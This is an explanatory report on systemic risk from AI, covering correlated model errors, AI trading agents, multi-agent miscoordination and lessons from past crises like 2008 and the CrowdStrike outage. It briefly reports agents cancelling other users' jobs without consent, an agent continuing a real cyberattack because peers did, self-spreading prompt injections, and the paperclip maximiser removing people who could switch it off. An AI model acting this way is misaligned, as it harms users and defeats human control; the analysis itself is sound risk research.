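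*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, distinguishes a single point of failure from a correlated loss, in which one outside event hits deployments that have no supplier in common. Examples include poisoned training data that affects every developer and a flaw in a protocol that nearly all agents use to connect to other software. The study also notes that if a company withdrew a widely used model, the risks of many businesses would change at once, even though nothing had broken.

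### Do different models fail together?

Different language models often make the same mistakes, so using models from different companies may reduce the risk of systemic failure less than it would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions from another. When two models were both wrong on a question from the first leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random errors would match a third of the time, because each question had three wrong options. On the second leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the models' errors matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random errors.

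Models from the same company agreed somewhat more often than models from different companies. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them on different designs. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

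Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this agreement arises partly because one wrong answer to a question is often more plausible than the rest. That helps explain the overlap, but it matters little to a firm that relies on a second model to catch the first one's mistakes. A better reason to be cautious about the findings is that Kim and colleagues tested models from 2025 and earlier, mostly on exam questions. Newer models make fewer errors on such questions, so even if a larger share of their errors overlap, they may not fail together more often.

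The pattern also appears in programming. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues in which twelve models wrote programs to solve 224 problems. Programs by different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the five had failed independently. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) concludes from evidence of this kind that a difference in provider or architecture is a weak sign that two models will fail independently.

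Kim and colleagues also simulated employers who use language models to screen job applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants randomly and independently, and each interviewed its top quarter, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a language model picked at random, about 20% got no interview, though some of them may have been unsuited to the job. If every firm used the same model and the same job description, 75% would get no interview.

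The same study found advantages in uniformity. In a simulated market where each applicant could accept only one job, applicants who found work ended up at firms they liked better when all firms used the same model, because applicants who got one offer tended to get others too. Among the markets that used language models, firms made the best hires when they used the latest model from each AI company, even though those models' errors were more alike than those of models picked at random, so accuracy can matter more than diversity.

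Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that sharing an accurate algorithm can make decisions worse even when nothing malfunctions. In their model, two firms take turns in random order to hire one person each from the same candidates. Each firm can use its own human evaluator or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. Under certain conditions on the errors in the rankings, there is always some such algorithm that both firms will choose, even though they would hire better people on average if both kept their evaluators.

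As an invented example, suppose two firms each hire one of the same three candidates, who are worth 10, 1 and 0 to an employer. The only possible mistake is to rank the best candidate last. Human evaluators make this mistake 20% of the time, independently of each other, while an algorithm makes it 10% of the time. If each firm uses its own evaluator, both overlook the best candidate only 4% of the time, and the two hires are worth an average of 10.6 in total. If both use the algorithm, they both overlook her 10% of the time, and the average total falls to 10.0. But if only one firm went back to its evaluator, its own hire would be worth 4.95 on average instead of 5.0, so neither firm gains by switching alone.

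*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. Slightly worse hiring is not a systemic failure anyway. Kleinberg and Raghavan's result matters here mainly because it explains why firms might all choose the same model even when they would be better off using different ones.

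### When AI traders agree

Financial markets offer a more direct test, because shared judgment there moves prices. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios. They then removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value. The remaining parts were correlated across models, more strongly for more capable ones. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. Seven models is a small sample, and the 21 pairs overlap because each model appears in six of them.

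If each trader's remaining action has variance σ<sup>2</sup>, and ρ is the average correlation between traders, then the average action of N traders has variance

(1 − ρ)σ<sup>2</sup>/N + ρσ<sup>2</sup>.

Only the first term shrinks as more traders join. Ross and colleagues estimated σ<sup>2</sup> at 0.021 and the second term at 0.010, so about half of the variance would remain no matter how many models one added. Ten independent models would remove 90% of it.

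Ross and colleagues also simulated a market in a single asset, whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. As AI traders replaced traders who bought and sold at random, the price followed the true value more closely. The researchers then gave every AI trader eight false comments in each round, all claiming that the displayed estimate of value was 25–30% too high. Under these conditions, adding AI traders made the price less accurate, and when all the traders were AI, the average pricing error reached five to seven times the baseline. The models had always traded in the right direction when the comments were neutral, but did so only 42% to 68% of the time, depending on the model, when the comments were false.

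This setup is close to a worst case. The traders were instructed in comments to act on the lower estimate, nobody contradicted those instructions, and all the traders in each market ran on the same model. Real markets also contain investors who could profit by betting against an obvious mistake. Still, agreement between the AI traders made the price more accurate when their information was good and less accurate when it was bad, so tests in ordinary conditions would not have revealed the problem.

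### Agents that get in each other's way

AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions, can also cause failures through their effects on one another. Hammond and colleagues (2025) divide these failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion.

Agents can fail to coordinate even when none of them makes an error. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine identical agents each chose between two services, A and B, without seeing the others' choices. Service A could complete six jobs and B two. If all nine agents responded to the same good news about A by choosing it, they completed six jobs and left B idle. If each had chosen A with a probability of 81%, they would have completed an average of 7.29 jobs. Copies of one model tend to crowd onto the same option because they reason alike from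 the same evidence.

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested five models in 77 scenarios where several people's requests competed for something they shared. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers wanted jobs run overnight on a budget too small for all of them. When one agent served everyone, Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible result. When each researcher had a separate agent, it achieved 30% if the agents could message each other and 7% if they couldn't. Many agents in the larger groups did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share that ever acted fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents often cancelled or cut back other agents' jobs without consent.

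A safety problem can go unattended for similar reasons. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of one manager and eight programmers, all AI agents, on building a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. No program could meet both the target for catching cases and the limit on costs. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for a single agent's. With the less capable Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about 1 point. On another task, however, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models tested, so greater capability doesn't always make teams less safe. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) had already found such gaps in a study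 of 12 tasks.

Srinivasan and colleagues attributed much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to check the whole system for danger, and more likely to ignore a problem they found or treat it as someone else's. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system.

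These experiments are about poor teamwork inside small groups. A systemic failure would require a fault to spread between organisations or appear in many of them at once. One possible route is a prompt injection, a hostile instruction hidden in text that an agent reads. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes injections that could copy themselves from agent to agent. Like other cascades, such an attack would die out if each infected agent passed it on to fewer than one other on average. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a subtler kind of spread, in which an agent justified continuing a real cyberattack by pointing to what its peers were doing.

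Darius and colleagues describe how agents trading electricity in a smart grid might herd together or keep prices high without explicitly agreeing to. They constructed these scenarios themselves, so the scenarios are a useful guide to what to look for but not evidence that such failures are likely.

### Speed

Suppose each firm that fails causes two more to fail, and the authorities need three hours to stop the chain. If each step takes an hour, 15 firms will have failed by then, counting the first. If each step takes ten minutes, but the system and the authorities' skill are the same, there is time for 18 steps and more than 500,000 failures, or for every firm to fail if there are fewer than that.

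Computers already trade faster than people can follow. On 6 May 2010, the price of a major US stock index future fell sharply and then recovered in what became known as a flash crash. Cecchetti and colleagues note that such crashes have so far done limited damage because prices soon recovered and few institutions were involved. They worry that AI could bring the same speed to slower parts of finance, and that fast processes are harder to stop once they go wrong. In Perrow's terms, AI would make those parts more tightly coupled.

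### Cyberattacks and shared cryptography

AI can also start a systemic failure from outside, by helping an attacker. In a letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors published in August 2026, Financial Stability Board chair Andrew Bailey warned that the most advanced AI might greatly change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk, and that this could undermine confidence across the whole market (Financial Stability Board, 2026). He called cyber risk the most immediate concern that such AI raises for the financial system. He also advised preparing for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*).

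Khiaonarong, Korpinen and Islam (2025) of the International Monetary Fund used Finnish data to simulate attacks on payments. End-of-day cash shortages were worst when the attack hit a major bank, or several banks through a shared service provider. An attack on the central payment system did less harm, despite its position in the network, because it was designed with effective ways of queuing payments and economising on cash.

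Martin reports that Britain's 2026 National Risk Register describes a worse case, in which attackers overwrite financial institutions' data. Repairs could take years, and customers who no longer trusted their account balances might start a bank run. By September 2026, companies such as Microsoft were issuing more security fixes than before, but attackers had not been seen widely exploiting the newly disclosed flaws.

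Companies with no supplier in common may still rely on the same cryptographic algorithms. If an attacker used AI to find a flaw in a widely used algorithm, buying software from several companies would give no protection if all of it relied on that algorithm. The repair would be slow even after someone had found a sound alternative, because every user would have to replace the flawed algorithm.

### Two analyses of AI in finance

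Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, describe mathematically how these mechanisms fit together. Both work in the US Federal Reserve system but write in their own names. They adapt the method banks use to estimate losses on loans, which multiplies the chance of default, the share of the money lost and the amount owed. For an AI agent, they multiply the chance of a harmful action, its severity and the "blast radius", or how much the agent can reach. In an invented example, an agent has access to 10,000 accounts and a 0.1% daily chance of making a mistake that costs $200 per account, so its expected cost is $2,000 a day. Limiting it to 100 accounts reduces that to $20.

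Nagaraj and Lee prove that when a large group of agents is built on one model, severe losses have a floor that doesn't fall as the group grows. Dividing the agents into separate segments can prevent contagion, but it doesn't lower the floor because the agents still share the model. Segmentation may also fail to stop a compromised agent that can persuade others through ordinary messages. A shared model also attracts attackers, since the potential gain may grow with the number of users while the cost of the attack stays the same.

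Nagaraj and Lee's boldest conclusion is that monitoring cannot substitute for prevention when harm is irreversible. This depends on their assumption that no review can intercept the irreversible action, which makes the conclusion unsurprising. The assumption would no longer hold for a bank that delayed large payments for a day before making them final. They describe their numbers as illustrative and leave fitting the model to real data as an open problem.

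Cecchetti and colleagues take a less mathematical approach. They consider which of eleven features of current AI contribute to each of five sources of systemic risk in finance: common exposure, links between institutions, promises of immediate payment that depend on slow-to-sell assets, services with no substitute, and borrowing that amplifies booms and busts. The difficulty of monitoring AI contributes to all five, while the small number of providers and the similarity of their models contribute to four each. The grid shows whether a feature contributes to a risk but not how much, so it works better as a checklist than as a ranking of dangers.

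AI could cause a systemic failure if many firms suddenly lost trust in the same model. Research has found that people are slow to trust algorithms, then rely on them heavily, but abandon them after a mistake faster than they would abandon a human adviser. If many firms have bought assets on a model's advice, the discovery of a flaw in the model could make them all sell at once, even if most of the advice was sound. Each would try to sell before the others did, as in a bank run. AI trained on past data may also underestimate rare disasters, and firms using similar models would then underestimate the same ones.

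Cecchetti and colleagues emphasise that these risks come from how firms and societies choose to use AI, and are not inherent in the technology.

### The AI investment boom

Investment in AI is another source of risk, whether or not the technology works. Investors have put so much money into AI companies and data centres that a fall in their value could hurt the wider economy. Martin cites estimates of AI-related spending from 1.8% to 5% of US GDP, depending on the measure used. According to the Financial Stability Board's summary of his letter, Bailey warned that growing use of borrowed money in equity markets, combined with high valuations, concentrated markets and optimism about AI, could amplify a future market fall.

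This danger is an ordinary case of forced sales by investors who have borrowed. Such sales could happen even if every AI system worked perfectly, for example if competition made AI so cheap that its owners couldn't earn enough to repay their debts. A serious technical failure, meanwhile, might stop hospitals or payments while hardly affecting share prices. Calling both "systemic risk from AI" invites confusion because they need different remedies. Bank capital rules would do little about faulty models, and making models safer would do little to stop investors from borrowing too much.

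Failures of AI systems and financial trouble in the AI industry can cause each other. A major failure could make investors doubt the whole industry, and an AI company that ran out of money might withdraw a model that thousands of firms relied on.

### How AI could make systems steadier

AI can also strengthen feedbacks that stabilise a system. The traders in Ross and colleagues' study corrected wrong prices quickly as long as their information was sound. Cecchetti and colleagues expect AI to help institutions identify and manage risks, and perhaps imagine extreme events for which past data are scarce. According to Martin, the Financial Stability Board is examining how financial firms can safely use the most advanced models to defend against cyberattacks. If AI finds a flaw and defenders repair it before attackers exploit it, the system becomes safer, though this depends on how quickly users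 install the repair.

Paliskara and colleagues found that simple changes could remove many of the problems between agents. In a simulated clinic, separate Opus 5 agents had a success rate of 70.5%. This rose to 95.3% when they were given stricter rules for booking urgent patients and told to act on information from any caller and to finish the booking before ending the call. A single agent serving everyone had a success rate of 84.3% without those instructions.

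Putting one agent in charge is often the easier way to prevent confusion between separate agents, but it also creates a single point of failure. If many organisations used the same model as their coordinator, they would have fewer everyday failures, but a fault in that model could affect them all at once.

### Where the comparison with finance breaks down

One can seldom say how close a system that relies on AI is to failure. Regulators can use a bank's balance sheet to compare its capital with its possible losses and estimate roughly how large a shock it could absorb. Models of contagion between banks work because capital and losses are both amounts of money. A hospital that uses AI to sort patients may have spare staff, paper records and a second model, but nobody can add these up into a figure to compare with the harm from a faulty update.

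Nobody has a good map of the dependencies either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that when different sectors use the same models, it is hard for developers and regulators to see everything that relies on them. A firm may use AI without knowing it, through software bought from a supplier that rents a model from someone else. Even a complete list of contracts would not show which models resemble each other for no visible reason, as the pair from Google and Writer do.

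Kikuchi (2026), in *The Innovation Tax*, claims to have found such a link in data on 809 US financial institutions, and describes the banking system as becoming "algorithmically coupled". Kikuchi measures how a bank's profitability changes when banks of similar size mention generative AI in their official filings. This may tell us something about competition or shared knowledge, but it can't show which banks use the same model or whether they would fail together.

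AI agents can also choose what to do. In most models of cascades, failures travel along fixed links according to fixed rules. Bank depositors make choices too, but economists can often predict them from what each depositor stands to gain. A capable agent might find a way around a broken service, which would contain the damage. It might also open a connection that nobody had planned, or carry out its task in a way that harms other users, as some of Paliskara and colleagues' agents did. If thousands of agents use the same model, they may all make the same choice within minutes.

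Finally, AI has no equivalent of a lender of last resort. A central bank can lend to a sound bank that runs short of cash, and can create as much of its own currency as it needs to do so. Cecchetti and colleagues add that central banks can also buy assets that nobody else will buy and supply one another with foreign currency. But no authority can create trustworthy AI on demand. Rival companies could take over some of the work, but if a provider with 60% of the market stopped, the companies with the other 40% would face two and a half times their usual load. They might fail from overload, as the surviving lines in a power grid can.

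Some AI failures are easier to repair than financial ones. A company can replace a faulty new model with an earlier version almost at once, whereas a bank cannot restore capital it has lost. This doesn't help if the earlier version has the same flaw. People may then have to do the work by hand, but Cecchetti and colleagues warn that they couldn't do so if they had lost the skills by relying on AI.

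## How severe have systemic failures been, and what stopped them?

Investigators have reconstructed several systemic failures in enough detail to show what started and stopped them. The table covers five, none of which AI caused: the 2008 financial crisis, the flash crash of May 2010, large blackouts in North America in 2003 and in Spain and Portugal in 2025, and the computer outage that followed a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in July 2024. Official bodies investigated the crisis, the crash and the blackouts, but the main technical account of the CrowdStrike outage is the company's own.

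| | Trigger | How it spread | Peak damage | Time to recover | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Financial crisis, 2008** | Fall in US house prices | Common exposure to mortgages, then panic among lenders | 8.8 million jobs and $19.2 trillion of household wealth lost in the US | Years | Public money and central bank lending |
| **Flash crash, 2010** | One very large automated sell order | Traders stopped buying | Share index down 5% in five minutes, some shares down to a cent | Minutes | A trading halt and the return of buyers |
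| **North American blackout, 2003** | Power line failures in Ohio | Overloads and power surges | 50 million people without power | Up to 4 days, longer in parts of Ontario | Automatic disconnection, then a restart |
| **Iberian blackout, 2025** | Rapidly rising voltage | Generators switched off one after another | All of mainland Spain and Portugal without power | 12 to 16 hours | Separation from neighbouring grids, then a restart |
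| **CrowdStrike outage, 2024** | Faulty software update | Common exposure | 8.5 million computers crashed | Hours to about 10 days | Withdrawal of the update, then manual repair |

### How the failures began and spread

The 2008 crisis combined most of the mechanisms that economists had described separately. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission traced it to the end of a housing bubble. Banks had packaged risky mortgages into securities and sold them around the world, so falling house prices hit many institutions at once. Many had also borrowed heavily, often through loans they had to renew every night. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008 and the insurer AIG came close to failing, lenders could not tell which other firms were sound, and credit markets seized up. The Commission found that regulators "thought risk had been diversified when, in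 fact, it had been concentrated". A month before Lehman failed, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York was still trying to find out what risks Lehman's derivatives contracts posed to other firms.

Uncertainty did similar damage in the flash crash, but within minutes. Gregg Berman, an official at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), described the investigation in a 2010 speech, *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*. At 2:32 p.m., a firm began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index through a program with no limit on price or speed. Buyers were already growing scarce. Standing offers to buy had covered about 100,000 contracts that morning, but only 15,000 by 2:40 and about 1,000 roughly four minutes later.

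The fall then spread to individual shares. Trading firms told the investigators that prices were moving so fast that they suspected faulty data. They couldn't trade safely on faulty data, and they were reluctant to trade even if the prices were real, so many stopped buying. Procter & Gamble shares were down 23% at one point and 36% a minute later. Berman was struck that buyers across the whole market had not put up $25 million for the shares when they were down 23%. Each firm had a sensible reason to withdraw, but by withdrawing together they removed the buyers they all relied on.

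The 2003 blackout developed slowly, then spread within minutes. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes almost two hours of computer failures at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, during which three of its major power lines failed. The task force blamed inadequate tree trimming near the lines and operators who neither understood their system well enough nor knew what state it was in. It concluded that people could have prevented the blackout. After another important line failed at about 4:06 pm, they had very little time left, and within about six minutes most of the affected region was dark. At one point, the flow of power between Ontario and Michigan swung from 3,700 megawatts in one direction to 2,100 in the other in roughly half a second.

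The cascade that blacked out Spain and Portugal took less than half a minute. The *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls the blackout the first of its kind because the problem was too much voltage. Generators producing 355 megawatts disconnected near Granada, and about 20 seconds later others producing 1,655 megawatts followed. Together, they had been producing the equivalent of about 8% of Spain's demand, which the trade publication Digital Substation puts at 25,638 megawatts.

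Those generators had been helping to keep the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, the part of an alternating current's power that moves back and forth without doing useful work. Each generator that switched off to protect itself from high voltage therefore pushed the voltage higher for the others. Spain had other equipment that could lower the voltage, but operators had to connect it by hand. About 58% of that equipment's capacity was in use when the trouble began, and operators had no time to connect the rest.

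In the CrowdStrike outage, an update crashed computers directly rather than through a chain of failures. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the update made the company's security program check a 21st item of data when the program had only 20. Trying to read the missing item crashed the computer. Earlier tests had missed the fault because they accepted any value for the 21st item, so the program never had to read it. CrowdStrike also released the update without first trying it on a small group of customers.

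Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the CrowdStrike update hit less than 1% of Windows machines. But many of those machines ran important services. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) scanned hospital systems over the internet and detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals (34%). The share of machines that fail is a poor measure of a systemic failure when everybody else depends on those machines.

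### Stopping the spread and restoring service

CrowdStrike withdrew its update after 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. That prevented new crashes, but computers that had already crashed could not stay running long enough to receive a repair, so staff had to go to each machine. Tully and colleagues found that 58% of the hospital services they timed recovered within six hours and 8% took more than two days.

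Automatic equipment contained the 2003 blackout. As the surge reached the long lines between Pennsylvania and New York, protective relays disconnected them, and further disconnections soon isolated the north-east. Similar devices protected generators from damage, so they could be restarted. The split spared the rest of the eastern grid from serious trouble, but it worsened the shortage in the north-east by cutting off about 3,700 megawatts of imports.

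The Iberian grid had automatic defences too, but they were unsuited to a failure involving high voltage. When supply falls short, grids disconnect some customers to bring demand back into balance. This happened in Spain and Portugal but could not stop the collapse, because lightly loaded lines tend to have higher voltage. Separation from France and Morocco kept the failure local. A small area of southern France lost power very briefly, and the rest of Europe had no noticeable disturbance.

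Restoring power took much longer than losing it. Power Peak Digest reports that by mid-afternoon Spain had eight separate areas running on power stations that can start without outside electricity, and that engineers had partly reconnected the country to the European grid. Some early attempts had failed. Portugal's transmission system was fully restored shortly after midnight, and Spain's at four in the morning.

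In the flash crash, an automatic halt stopped futures trading for five seconds, long enough for buyers to begin returning. Individual shares kept falling for a while, then recovered as traders checked their data. The exchanges later cancelled trades made at least 60% away from the last normal price, in 286 securities according to the SEC. Uncoordinated pauses can also do harm. Berman explained that many firms' own automatic pauses started at different times and left the market short of buyers. Regulators responded with a common rule that paused trading in a share if its price moved 10% within five minutes.

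The 2008 crisis was the only one of the five that required a large political decision while it was still spreading. The U.S. Treasury's *The Financial Crisis Response In Charts* (2012) records that the government put $245 billion into more than 700 banks and had received $264 billion back by April 2012. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve also committed up to $182 billion to AIG. The Federal Reserve had begun emergency lending and started supplying dollars to other central banks in December 2007.

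The Treasury credits these programmes with preventing the collapse of the financial system, though it was judging its own work. But the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that the government was badly prepared and made the panic worse by rescuing the bank Bear Stearns, letting Lehman fail and then saving AIG. Both views can be right, since a badly handled rescue can still prevent a collapse. The Commission described the choice in 2008 as between spending trillions and risking total collapse. Nobody can know how far the crisis would have gone without the rescue.

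### How much harm did they do?

The financial crisis cost far more than the blackouts. *Financial Regulatory Reform* (2013), by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, gives a range for lost output from a few trillion dollars to more than $10 trillion. The task force put the US cost of the 2003 blackout at $4 billion to $10 billion. Recovery from the crisis was also far slower. US output was still 5.5% below its potential at the end of 2011, and it took until 2015 for the White House (2015) to report that the main indicators had passed their pre-crisis levels.

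Deaths are harder to count, because most are indirect and death certificates rarely mention a blackout or a banking crisis. Anderson and Bell (2012), in *Lights Out*, compared deaths in New York City during the 2003 blackout with the number normally expected. They estimated about 90 extra deaths, many more than people noticed at the time. Deaths from disease rose by about 25% (95% confidence interval 12% to 41%). The estimate covers only one city, so the total for the whole blackout could be considerably higher.

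It is uncertain whether the financial crisis raised or lowered total deaths. Chang, Stuckler and colleagues (2013) compared suicides in 54 countries with earlier trends and estimated about 4,900 more than expected in 2009 (interval 3,900 to 5,900). But Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and colleagues (2024), in *Lives vs. Livelihoods*, found that US death rates fell most in the areas where unemployment rose most, partly because the air became cleaner. A recession in a rich country can therefore cause thousands of suicides and still lower total deaths. Tully and colleagues found that 239 of the services disrupted during the CrowdStrike outage had a direct role in patient care, but they did not estimate deaths.

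None of these failures came close to a global catastrophe. If a global catastrophe starts at about 800 million deaths, that threshold is more than 160,000 times the estimated number of additional suicides in 2009. The 2003 blackout cut off power to less than 1% of the world's population, and only for days. However, counting deaths at the time leaves out later political effects, such as those some historians trace to the 1931 banking crisis.

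These failures were even further from being existential catastrophes, which require permanent harm. The financial crisis came closest to causing lasting harm. The GAO report notes that long unemployment could erode people's skills and reduce their later earnings. Such losses are serious for those affected, but the crisis left humanity's long-term prospects intact.

### What does containment prove?

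In every case, something stopped the failure well before it reached the whole world. What stopped it ranged from relays to a vote in Congress, and several of these worked even though no one had planned for that particular event. This is good evidence that modern systems contain many places where a failure can stop, and models of cascades leave most of them out.

But the help nearly always came from somewhere that was still working. Spain could reconnect to a European grid that had stayed up. Hospitals had staff who could walk to a crashed computer, and more than 99% of the world's Windows machines were unaffected. The 2008 crisis was global, yet governments could still borrow, and power stations, courts and food suppliers kept operating. The five cases therefore give little evidence about a failure that also disabled the rescuers. Such a failure would have to cross barriers that stopped all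 five, which is a reason to think it unlikely, but we can't measure how unlikely directly from these cases.

Some failures are also more likely than others to get a good inquiry. All five struck rich countries whose governments and companies could still investigate them afterwards.

### How much can a short record rule out?

Even a long list of past crises only loosely limits how likely such a crisis is to bring down civilisation. *Systemic Banking Crises Revisited* (Laeven and Valencia, 2018) counts 151 systemic banking crises from 1970 to 2017, none of which did so. If each had an independent chance *p* of causing collapse, the probability of seeing no collapse in 151 crises would be (1 − *p*)<sup>151</sup>, which falls below 5% once *p* exceeds about 2%. A chance above about 2% per crisis is therefore hard to believe.

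At roughly three crises a year, however, a 2% risk of collapse per crisis amounts to about 6% a year, which would make a collapse within ten years almost as likely as not. Hardly anyone thinks the risk from banking crises is that high, but this judgment rests on knowledge of how crises work and how governments respond. The absence of a collapse since 1970 cannot by itself rule out a risk that high. The record is therefore little help in telling whether the yearly risk is 1% or 0.001%, and both would matter if the outcome were permanent.

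### Heavy tails

Short records are especially misleading when losses have a heavy tail, meaning that very large losses are much less rare than they would be under a bell curve. Losses from wars, earthquakes and financial crises vary far more than human height, which has a thin tail: nobody is ten times as tall as average. Heavy tails are commonly modelled with a power law, in which the chance of a loss of at least *x* is proportional to *x*<sup>−α</sup>. A smaller α means a heavier tail. With α = 1, a loss of at least 10*x* is a tenth as likely as a loss of at least *x*.

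Suppose blackouts that affect at least a million people happen once a year on average. Under a power law with α = 1, those that affect at least 10 million happen once a decade, and those that affect at least 100 million happen once a century. There is about an 82% chance that 20 years of records would include no blackout of at least 100 million people. Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2007) found that the sizes of North American blackouts from 1984 to 1998 roughly fit a power law, with a tail at least this heavy.

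Extending such a curve to a global catastrophe requires a large extrapolation. Suppose, for illustration, that a systemic failure kills at least 90 people once a decade. A catastrophe that killed 800 million people would be about 8.9 million times that threshold.

| α | Average time between events with 800 million deaths | Chance per century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 89 million years | About 1 in 900,000 |
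| 0.5 | About 30,000 years | About 1 in 300 |

The answer changes by a factor of 3,000 depending on α, and a handful of disasters is too few to estimate α precisely. The usual estimate has a standard error of about α divided by the square root of the number of large events. With five events and an estimate of 0.75, the error is about 0.34, so both rows of the table would fit the data. The five cases here are even less useful because their damage is measured in different units.

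There are also good reasons not to extend the curve that far. A blackout cannot affect more people than the grid serves, and the mechanisms that make one blackout larger than another may have nothing to do with how hundreds of millions of people could die. Heavy tails are a strong reason not to treat the worst event so far as the worst possible one, but they give little support to any particular probability of catastrophe.

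### Growing dependence

A system's past record is most informative when the system has not changed. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that the debt held by US financial firms had more than doubled relative to the economy in the decades before the crisis, while technology had made finance faster and more complex. When US hospitals kept their records on paper, an update from one security company could not have disrupted a third of them. Decades of safe operation under older arrangements are weaker evidence of safety today if hospitals, banks and power stations now depend on the same few suppliers.

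People also repair systems after they fail. US banks had added nearly $400 billion of capital by 2012, and CrowdStrike now releases updates of this kind in stages. Such repairs probably make the same failure less likely or less severe the next time. They protect less against new kinds of failure, as the Iberian grid's automatic defences showed. Growing dependence on these systems is a good reason to discount older evidence, but without a measure of how well repairs are keeping up, it doesn't show that the overall risk is rising.

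### Events that leave no observers

A disaster that killed everyone would leave nobody to look back on it, so anyone looking back will find an unbroken record of survival, whether such disasters are common or rare. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) called the resulting gap in the evidence an "anthropic shadow".

A simple calculation shows when the gap is large. Suppose a certain type of disaster has probability *p* of happening in a given period, and probability *q* of killing everyone if it does. Among worlds that still have observers at the end, the share that went through the disaster is

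*p*(1 − *q*)/(1 − *pq*).

If *p* is 50% and *q* is 90%, the share is only about 9%, so survivors would badly underestimate how often such disasters happen. If *q* is 1, no survivor finds a disaster in the record. But if *q* is 5%, the share is about 49%, very close to the true rate of 50%.

Philosophers disagree about whether survival is evidence of safety. Some argue that it is not, because people could not have observed anything else. John Leslie's example of a firing squad suggests that it is. A prisoner who is still alive after fifty marksmen have fired should suspect that they meant to miss, even though he could not have observed his own death. By the same reasoning, a long history of survival is evidence that the risk of extinction is low, though how strong that evidence is depends on whether people should treat their own existence as something that might not have happened.

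This dispute matters less for systemic failures. A blackout or a banking crisis has a *q* of practically zero, and even a global collapse that killed a tenth of humanity would leave billions of people to remember it. The absence of any such collapse in modern times is therefore evidence that such collapses are rare, though the record is short. Missing observers are a serious problem only for estimates of complete extinction, where no number of contained failures can show that uncontained ones are rare.

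## Could a chain of AI failures bring down civilisation?

No recorded systemic failure has come close to ending civilisation, so the case that one involving AI could do so rests more on argument than precedent. The philosophers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Adam Bales have each made such an argument. Both describe many moderate harms that together weaken society, and neither argument starts with a machine that tries to conquer the world.

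### Decisive and accumulative catastrophes

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Under the decisive hypothesis, one abrupt event kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh's main example is Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an imagined machine that is far more intelligent than people and has the sole goal of making paperclips. It takes over computers, factories and power supplies to make more paperclips, and it gets rid of people because they might switch it off. It becomes harder to stop as it gains power.

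According to the accumulative hypothesis, smaller AI harms wear down society's resilience over time, until a trigger causes a permanent collapse. The harms come from many AI systems, each affecting only some parts of society, and the damage grows as their effects combine. Kasirzadeh compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, which hardly matter individually but together can change the climate irreversibly. She allows for partial recoveries during the general decline.

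A simple invented model shows how this could work. Suppose one shock hits a society each year, and the society can absorb any shock smaller than its resilience, which starts at 100. Shock sizes follow an exponential distribution with an average of 10, so the chance that a shock exceeds a resilience of R is e<sup>−R/10</sup>.

| Resilience | Chance per year of a shock too large to absorb |
|---|---|
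| 100 | About 1 in 22,000 |
| 50 | About 1 in 150 |
| 20 | About 1 in 7 |

The shocks are the same in every row. If AI harms removed 6 points of resilience a year and repairs restored 4, resilience would fall from 100 to 20 in 40 years, and the yearly risk would rise about 3,000-fold. If repairs restored all 6 points, the risk wouldn't rise. The accumulative hypothesis therefore depends on damage outpacing repair for a long time.

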